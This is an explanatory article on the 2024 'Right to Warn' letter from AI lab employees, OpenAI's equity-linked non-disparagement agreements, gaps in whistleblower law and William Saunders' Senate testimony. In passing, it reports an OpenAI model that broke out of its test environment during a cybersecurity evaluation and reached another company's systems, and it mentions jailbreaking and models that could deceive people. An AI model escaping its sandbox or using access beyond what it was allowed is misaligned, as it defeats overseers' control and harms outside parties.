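# The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and William Saunders' Senate testimony on OpenAI

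## Who signed the letter, and the exit agreements that led to it

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles that would let staff warn outsiders about the technology's dangers. On 17 September 2024, one of the thirteen, William Saunders, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee under oath why he had left OpenAI. He attached the letter to his prepared statement, the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

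OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and became widely known through its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Google DeepMind is Google's central AI laboratory. Both, like their rival Anthropic, are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their shared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Saunders described it to the senators as systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most of the jobs people do. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the same hearing that many people inside the companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024).

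### The thirteen signatories

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all of whom had already left. The other six signed anonymously, four of them while still working at the company. The two signatories from Google DeepMind were Ramana Kumar, a former employee, and Neel Nanda, a current employee who had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while employed at either company. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter but were not signatories.

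An early New York Times report, which the NZ Herald also carried, described a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees, two fewer than the published list. The Times counted the two DeepMind signatories separately, so they do not account for the gap, and the newspaper did not explain the difference. The New York Post (2024) reported eleven OpenAI signatories "as of Tuesday", the day of publication, so two of the anonymous signatures may have come in late.

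Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked there for three years as a member of technical staff. His team, first called Alignment and later Superalignment, researched ways for people to understand and control AI systems, including systems more capable than their supervisors. He resigned in February 2024. He told TIME he had joined hoping to find a company working on hard political questions, such as how much power people keep in a society once a machine can do their jobs. In his view, OpenAI put those questions off after ChatGPT in favour of "the next new shiny product". In his Senate testimony he said he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI".

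He complained in part that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days. But the law firm WilmerHale then investigated and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and two of the new directors described him as "highly forthcoming".

Wainwright gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI to the Spanish news agency EFE in the week of the letter, in an interview that the Ecuadorian site Primicias ran under the title *Cambiará el mundo* ("It will change the world"). He had worked on practical alignment, which meant keeping OpenAI's strongest models safe and in line with human values, and began working on superalignment after ChatGPT's launch. He said he had not come across anything "terrifying", but he left because the company had changed from a nonprofit laboratory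 into a business that he thought was driven day to day almost entirely by profit. He thought AGI was possible within about five years, though it might take much longer.

Wainwright's criticism was milder than Saunders'. He thought the companies lacked time more than safety measures, because OpenAI and Google were racing each other, and he expected the large firms to obey regulation once it passed. He said that nobody wants a disaster, but that this does not mean anyone will take the time to prevent one. His departure date is less certain than the others'. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, still described him as an OpenAI researcher on 15 May, and the letter lists him as a former employee on 4 June, so he probably left between those dates.

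Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted AGI for 2050. By June 2024 he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of it by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo says Altman claimed to agree, but little then changed. He also believed that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, and cited a test of a new Bing search engine in India, though Microsoft disputes his account. He quit in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That August he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained.

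The letter lists Hilton and Ziegler as former OpenAI employees, and the Times report does not give their jobs there, when they left or why.

Apart from the India test, these accounts contain few incidents that an outsider could check. Saunders, Wainwright and Kokotajlo left over concerns about OpenAI's direction and whether its leaders would slow down when it mattered. The Times noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a utilitarian-inspired movement that works to prevent existential threats from AI and that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios. A sceptic could therefore attribute the resignations to strong views about AI risk that the employees already held when they joined. That explanation fits Kokotajlo's background better than it fits his forecasts, which grew far more alarming as he watched the technology improve. It also leaves out what employees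 risked by speaking up, which depended on the papers OpenAI gave them when they left.

### How the exit paperwork worked

Start-up employees often accept a relatively low salary in return for equity, a share in the company's value that may later be worth millions. Equity vests over time, and people who resign normally expect to keep the vested part, which they have already earned. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told the news site Vox that a company's threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

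OpenAI's exit process began with a separation letter. Departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity units, according to the Vox reporting that Hasnain quotes. Some of the terms were standard. A leaked copy of the agreement barred the employee from filing any complaint or lawsuit over the released claims, except for charges before government agencies that nobody can legally waive.

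The agreement's unusual provisions forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had earned at the company. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, reported these terms, and Simon Willison reproduced the key passage of her article on his website.

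The secrecy clause did much to keep the arrangement going. Current employees could not learn from former colleagues what they would face when they left, and a journalist who noticed how rarely former staff criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were content or contractually bound to silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a web forum, put the number of silenced former employees in the hundreds and argued that many current staff were unaware of it.

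A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with facts that are already public. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information, flattering or not. A former researcher who reads about a product launch in the newspaper and calls it reckless would breach only the non-disparagement agreement. Publishing an internal test result without comment would breach the confidentiality agreement, but perhaps not the non-disparagement agreement. Companies have an interest in confidentiality because they have trade secrets to protect. A lifelong ban on criticism is harder to justify, and a ban on mentioning that ban is harder still.

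Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million by his own account to the Times, or about $2 million according to a later TIME profile, and it made up the vast majority of what he owned. If he signed the exit agreement, he could keep the equity but could never publicly explain that he had left because he no longer trusted the company. He refused to sign, though he expected to lose all of it. This left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI and to tell people about the agreement, but his confidentiality obligations still prevented him from saying everything he knew.

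Saunders signed the letter. He testified under oath to the Senate subcommittee that OpenAI gave every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement, that those who refused to sign it would lose all their equity, and that those who signed had to keep the agreement secret. He said the experience had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems at their company. His account matches Piper's description on each of these points.

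In a forum thread titled *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, a reader asked Saunders that question. Under the agreement's secrecy clause, a truthful yes would have been a breach. A commenter in the thread pointed out that staff could sell their units only in an annual sale that OpenAI controlled. A former employee therefore had reason to worry about losing access to the sale as well as having the units cancelled outright. TIME reported that Saunders had signed to keep the right to sell.

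### From the May resignations to the letter

The exit agreements became public as OpenAI was losing both leaders of its Superalignment team. On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving, and Jan Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing resources the company had at the time. It dissolved the team the month they left. Leike had managed Saunders for much of Saunders' time at OpenAI.

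Sutskever and Leike gave very different reasons for leaving. Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman the previous November, said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally and was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May. Neither signed the open letter, though the Times reported that their exits spurred other former employees to speak out.

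Vox published its disclosure, Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), on 17 May, the same day as Fortune's report. Altman replied on X within a day, confirming that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity but saying that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in running the company. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reported both his denial that the clause had ever been used and his claim not to have known about it.

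None of the reports from those weeks names a former employee who lost vested equity, so Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken any remains unrefuted. It is a limited defence, because a threat works when people believe it, even if the company never carries it out.

On 22 May, Vox published a second article based on leaked company documents, which cast doubt on Altman's claim not to have known about the provision. In a message to staff, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and said that the team had caught it about a month earlier, which would be April, when Kokotajlo resigned. Yet Kwon had signed a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. Altman had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, and these gave the company sweeping powers over that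 equity.

Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, since chief executives sign long documents without reading them closely, and the letter with the plainest wording bore Kwon's name. Still, Altman had signed the legal basis for the threat thirteen months before he denied knowing about it. In an April 2025 declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was not a disinterested witness, since he then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

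OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed, and it wrote to former staff to tell them. For a while outsiders could not tell how far the release extended, because few people publicly confirmed that they had received it. The forum post on canaries suggested adapting a method used by companies that may not reveal secret surveillance orders. Such a company can post a notice that it has never received an order, then take the notice down if it receives one. Similarly, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI could say so, and readers could infer that those who stayed silent might still be bound.

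The open letter appeared on 4 June, eighteen days after Piper's first article. The Institute for Law & AI treats the exit paperwork as the controversy that led to the letter, and the order of events supports that reading. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge. OpenAI had already backed down on non-disparagement, but its confidentiality agreements were still in force, and both Kokotajlo and Saunders told TIME that these were broad enough to make speaking publicly risky. OpenAI had also told Saunders that it did not intend to enforce his non-disparagement agreement, but he gave the interview believing he might still lose access to equity worth millions of dollars.

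## The letter's argument and its four principles

The open letter fills little more than a page. Its signatories begin with their belief in AI's "unprecedented benefits", then make an argument that breaks down into seven premises:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks.
2. AI companies hold information about those risks that outsiders lack.
3. The companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and their own governance structures do not cure this.
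4. Government oversight is weak.
5. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
6. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.
7. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not help, because it covers illegal acts and the law does not yet regulate many of these risks.

The signatories conclude that companies should promise to let their employees speak, on terms that the four principles set out.

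### How well the premises hold up

The signatories took their claim about risk largely from the companies. The footnotes to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quote OpenAI's pledge to "operate as if these risks are existential" and Google DeepMind's view that future systems could plausibly deceive people or conduct offensive cyber operations. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 29 countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A sceptic can answer that these are only predictions. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day as the letter, described the past year's harms from language models as "funnier than they have been terrifying".

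That criticism has become harder to defend. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The letter's argument also does not depend on a disaster having already happened. The signatories list risks that range from deeper inequality to human extinction, and a reader who dismisses extinction may still accept the others.

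Kokotajlo himself supplied an objection to the claim about inside information. Gazetteer SF reported that when the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork pressed him for examples of recklessness, he replied that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI. That may be true of the general danger, but outsiders can't learn from public sources whether a company finished its tests on a particular model. The companies may not know much about the risks either. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), the former OpenAI director called the science of measuring AI risks "extremely immature." Employees may know better than outsiders how carefully a company looked for danger, but still not know how dangerous the model is.

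The phrase "bespoke structures of corporate governance" fits OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled a business. When that board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to quit, and their equity stood to be worth millions if the company kept growing. Altman returned and most of the directors left. Toner wrote that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Although she was on the losing side, the outcome supports her claim.

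Companies also have a financial reason to be careful. Saunders made this point to the senators when he compared a large AI disaster to Chernobyl, which set back the whole nuclear industry. The comparison also shows why this incentive is weaker than it looks. A company that launches first keeps the gain, but its competitors and the public would share the damage from an accident.

The signatories were right about government oversight in the United States in 2024. "We don't have a general law that regulates tech at all," the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba said in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, before and after release. Toner told the senators that the value of sharing them would depend on details such as timing and access.

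The signatories tied their case to the absence of regulation more closely than they needed to. Lawmakers have since passed some rules, but insiders would still be useful even under strong oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

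The letter's principles also define insiders too narrowly. They would not cover the outside researchers who do a large share of the safety testing on frontier models. A company can revoke these researchers' access when they find something inconvenient, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

Confidentiality agreements are one of three main forces that keep employees quiet, according to Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. The others are the companies' informal power, such as their ability to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. Her comments appear in a commentary by Mowshowitz (2024), *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*.

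The agreements can silence people even when a court would not enforce them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Congress's audit office found in March 2026 that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

### The gap in whistleblower law

In the Times report that the NZ Herald carried, Lessig, the group's lawyer, said that whistleblower protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity, but that AI employees need to be able to discuss risks and potential harms freely.

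Toner told the Senate hearing that technology companies face so little regulation that many worrying practices break no law. A potential whistleblower would have to guess whether a concern was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to cover it. Saunders asked for protections that also apply to a "suspected harm or risk imposed on society", and for a government contact who would understand the issue and could act on it. According to Hendrix's transcript, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed that a company's failure to develop safety features might be harmful without being illegal.

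A hypothetical case shows the limits of the law. An engineer in California tests her company's new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Her team planned three weeks of tests, but managers end testing after one week and release the model to meet the launch date they promised customers. No law required the tests. The engineer thinks the launch is dangerous and wants to tell a government agency, but she fears the company will fire her.

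California's main whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, would give little protection to an AI company employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law. It protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies the lack of protection for reporting lawful dangers as the most important gap. Some federal statutes protect workers in particular industries, such as railways and food, but no such statute covers the AI industry. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person give officials a trade secret in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

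If the company fired her, she could sue under the common law, the law judges make through their decisions, which generally forbids employers to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Gantt writes in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that an employee in this position might win. LawAI warns that even a lawyer would often struggle to predict the result, and the engineer has to judge her chances before she speaks.

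She would be better off in Illinois, where the law protects employees who disclose what they believe in good faith to be a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as another exception. A newer California law, SB 53, covers some safety staff, but unless the company has broken that law, the danger they disclose must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

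Bullock and Arnold use a similar hypothetical, in which the tests do find that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks and the company misrepresents the results. They consider it "highly uncertain" whether even that company has broken the law. The engineer has less to report because her company stopped the tests. She cannot name the danger they would have found, so she might struggle to show a "specific" one even in Illinois.

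Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, got around the gap by claiming that Facebook had misled investors, which gave her the SEC's protection. The engineer could try the same if her company had made false claims to investors about its testing, but her protection would then depend on those claims rather than on how dangerous the model was.

### What the four principles ask for

The principles are voluntary promises that would bind only companies that accepted them. Under the first, a company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticizing it over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit. An engineer could resign, keep her equity and tell a newspaper that her former employer takes too many risks. She could not rely on this promise if she revealed confidential information, such as the fact that the company's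 tests lasted one week. The promise also does not cover other punishments, such as dismissal.

Under the second principle, a company would provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that employees can check for themselves that the process cannot identify them. The engineer could use it to report the shortened tests to all three, though none would have to reply or act. If only six people knew that the tests had stopped early, managers could still make a good guess at who reported it, whatever software the process used.

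In OpenAI's first response to the letter, spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said OpenAI already had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including an anonymous integrity hotline.

On that description, the hotline meets the principle only in part. Held did not say that callers could verify their anonymity, or that their reports would reach regulators or an independent organisation. OpenAI could have arranged an independent recipient without Congress, though it could fairly reply that no US agency had the specific task of receiving such reports. LawAI wants lawmakers to create a formal channel for them.

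A route to the board is also of little use if people are fired for using it. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. He says he had shared a memo about weak security with the board and received an official warning for it. By his account, the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after Aschenbrenner told it.

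Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former staff openly raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected. The engineer could write under her own name that the company should test its models for longer.

It is less clear whether she could mention the one-week test. A company could try to classify much of its testing as trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company had kept a promise about its culture. Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be "entirely uncontroversial", but added "good luck with the third".

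Only the fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would protect employees who publish confidential information. The signatories accept that employees should not release such information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. They may go public if other processes have failed, or while no adequate process exists.

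If the engineer's company had no such process, she could tell the public that it had cut the tests from three weeks to one. She should still leave out any attack methods the tests had revealed, since the public does not need them to understand her warning. If the company did have a process, she would have to use it first. Suppose the board then told her that one week was enough. The signatories do not say whether the process would have failed or she would simply have lost the argument, or who would decide.

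The condition gives companies a reason to build the channel, because once it exists, employees would no longer be free to go directly to the public. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler both said the letter's purpose was to create a procedure that people actually use.

### The objection about confidential information

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the letter "a serious error". He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary, but thought disclosing confidential information from frontier labs could be "outright dangerous". He believed the letter's proposed policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they personally saw fit. He would have accepted a narrower request for the freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

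Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. He argued that their leaders had long let staff talk openly about AI catastrophe, asking only that they keep confidences. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might wreck a launch or attack it afterwards.

Achiam's "carte blanche" objection is largely accurate for a company that accepts the principle before it has an adequate internal process, because each employee would then judge what to publish. Once that process exists, employees must try it first, and "carte blanche" is a poor description of the promise.

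Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed his prediction about meetings. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to get her view on ethical concerns, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was raising concerns inside the company, not publishing its secrets, so her example answers only part of the objection.

In defending the letter, Hilton praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, as "well-drafted and thorough". But he warned that the teams who apply it may have little recourse if the company gives them too little time. Achiam's narrower alternative would not help a team that ran out of time, because that fact may itself be confidential.

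Mowshowitz took a position between them. He rejected the "carte blanche" reading but thought the fourth principle went too far as written, partly because he did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate. He distinguished being fired from losing equity or being sued, and thought it highly reasonable to ask, at a minimum, that companies not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. He argued that in an extreme case, employees should break the rules and accept the consequences.

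Achiam's worry also has legal support. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers copy it. Bullock and Arnold favour protecting reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials, which would exclude disclosures to the media. This would meet most of Achiam's objection and still give the engineer somewhere to report concerns, provided the officials had the expertise and power to act.

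Platformer also complained that people warning of such grave dangers had offered so few details. The only specific allegation it found in Kokotajlo's Times interview was the disputed Bing test. The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements, and Kokotajlo told Hard Fork that these made it "tricky" to give details.

Outsiders cannot test that explanation, because employees might stay silent whether or not they know a damaging secret. Nanda said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and that he signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI must prove itself worthy of public trust.

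Platformer also complained that such letters have "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality does not explain this omission, because the signatories could have proposed how long a company should test a new model, or which results should stop a launch, without revealing any secrets.

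## What Saunders told the Senate, claim by claim

The subcommittee called its hearing *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, took over while Blumenthal went to vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists three witnesses besides Saunders. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, was chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face but spoke for herself. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

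Hawley remarked that the executives who had previously testified always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they said. Saunders had a financial interest in staying silent, since he believed that speaking out might cost him OpenAI equity worth millions. Of his six main claims, three concerned OpenAI, which he had left seven months earlier, and three concerned AI itself.

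### Security at OpenAI

Saunders testified that for "long periods of time" OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including the language model GPT-4. Someone who copied such a model could run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

This claim is first-hand, since Saunders was describing what he himself could have done, but it is hard for outsiders to check. He did not explain the flaws, date them or say whether OpenAI had fixed them, and he did not allege that anyone had used them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the colleague whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, had also complained to the board about weak security, but his general complaint does not confirm these particular flaws. OpenAI holds the records that would settle the matter. After the company fired three safety researchers in 2026, Nolan (2026)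 observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Saunders told the senators that security was weak because OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. He thought this was dangerous because a foreign government might steal a powerful system before anyone understood what it could do, and the United States and that country would then each fear how the other might use it.

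### Release dates and safety tests

Saunders said that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Under questioning, he said the company would often set a release date and promise it to customers, and only then decide how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics", according to Hendrix's transcript. His own job was research on controlling AI systems. He did not name the launches he had in mind or say how he knew their schedules.

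Toner gave the example of GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant, launched in May 2024. She said OpenAI released it the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and that people inside the company had raised concerns that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch. She and Saunders had both left by then, so neither was an eyewitness. OpenAI did test the model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with help from the internet or from the model. But a list of tests cannot show whether the staff had enough time to do them well.

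Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI did "extensive testing" and brought in outside experts before releasing any new system, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said it was a fair way to describe OpenAI's activities but left out how much testing was enough and who decided. A safety team, she said, might help design a product from the start or might receive it a couple of weeks before the deadline. On her account, Altman's assurance and Saunders' complaint could both be true, though she said she was speaking of the industry and had no specific incident at OpenAI in mind.

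OpenAI's spokesperson had answered the same criticism in June by expressing confidence in the company's "scientific approach to addressing risk", the NZ Herald reported. The company also had a more substantial defence, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Saunders told the Times that he had not signed up for that attitude.

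David Robinson, a better-placed insider, renewed the criticism two years later. He resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he says he led the writing of the safety reports for major launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his essay and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's account makes it harder to dismiss Saunders as a researcher who misunderstood how launches worked, though it doesn't prove that managers cut particular tests short while Saunders was there.

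### The Microsoft test in India

Toner's other example was about Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, which used OpenAI's models in its Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Toner told the senators that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.

Kokotajlo had made a similar allegation in June 2024, and said others had told him about the missing approval. He said the safety board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

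According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft later abandoned that denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation followed an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Jacob Hilton, one of the letter's signatories, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". If Madhyamam's report is right, Toner and Kokotajlo were correct about which model Microsoft had used.

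Microsoft has also written that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. This could be true even if the test in India was unapproved, because a review before the worldwide launch could still have come too late to protect the people who had used the model in India.

The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI itself was hasty, because Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI's part was its leaders' conduct afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell his board about the unapproved test, and that he told the board the safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved one.

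TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the India launch as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in 2023. It also reports that OpenAI's lawyers got a witness named Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The jury sided with Altman in May 2026, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, but Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission for profit, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

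### The end of the Superalignment team

Saunders said the leaders of his former team and many of its key researchers had "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". He worked on the team until February 2024, so he could have seen any shortage himself, but its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left three months after he did.

Reporting from May 2024 supports his claim about resources. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received the computing power OpenAI had pledged. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

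One of the sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether its pledge meant 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent a year. Under the smaller figure, a first-year budget far below 20 per cent would not necessarily have broken the promise. But Saunders claimed only that the team was short of resources, and under either reading it was, because its requests for chips kept failing.

The evidence for his account of why people left was weaker. By August 2024, Fortune had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman. Fortune's list does not show that they all left over computing power, and Sutskever had given a different reason for leaving. Leike's complaint was closer to the one Saunders described. Blumenthal quoted Leike to the senators as saying that his disagreement with OpenAI's leadership had "finally reached a breaking point", and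 asked the witnesses whether they shared Leike's concerns.

Saunders listed what OpenAI would have to solve before it had models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. It would need security good enough to prevent theft and a way to supervise models smarter than their supervisors. It would also need a defence against jailbreaking, in which users get a model to give help that its makers have tried to block. Jailbreaking worked on every AI system of the time.

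OpenAI moved the remaining members of Saunders' team into its wider research groups. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days later the company announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to prepare recommendations for the full board. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was already training its next frontier model. In 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic, but it declined to tell TechCrunch how it now approached the alignment of AGI, the problem the team had worked on.

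### The programming olympiad

OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, five days before the hearing. Saunders, who had spent years in high school training for an international computer science competition, told the senators that the system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal". He had no inside knowledge of o1, and his claim about the gold medal conflicts with OpenAI's published results.

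OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports how a version of o1 trained further on programming performed at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, above the threshold for gold.

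Saunders reported the gold but didn't mention that the system had been allowed 10,000 attempts. With that many attempts, a system can succeed without identifying which of its answers is right. Under contest rules, choosing well was a large part of the task, since OpenAI's system would have averaged only 156 points if it had picked its 50 submissions at random. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team, who posts on the programming site Codeforces as yummy, wrote that the best of the 10,000 submissions still left "a ways to go" to top human performance.

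He was right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date. In 2025 OpenAI entered the olympiad's online track with general-purpose models that it had not specially trained for the event, and reached a gold-medal score under the same time and submission limits as human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* notes that the 2024 system had narrowly missed a bronze.

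### Biological weapons

Saunders called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He took that reason almost word for word from OpenAI's safety report on the model, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes. He left out the company's reasons for calling the danger limited. OpenAI said that o1-preview and o1-mini, the versions it had released, gave biology experts no new knowledge and could not replace the laboratory skills that non-experts lack.

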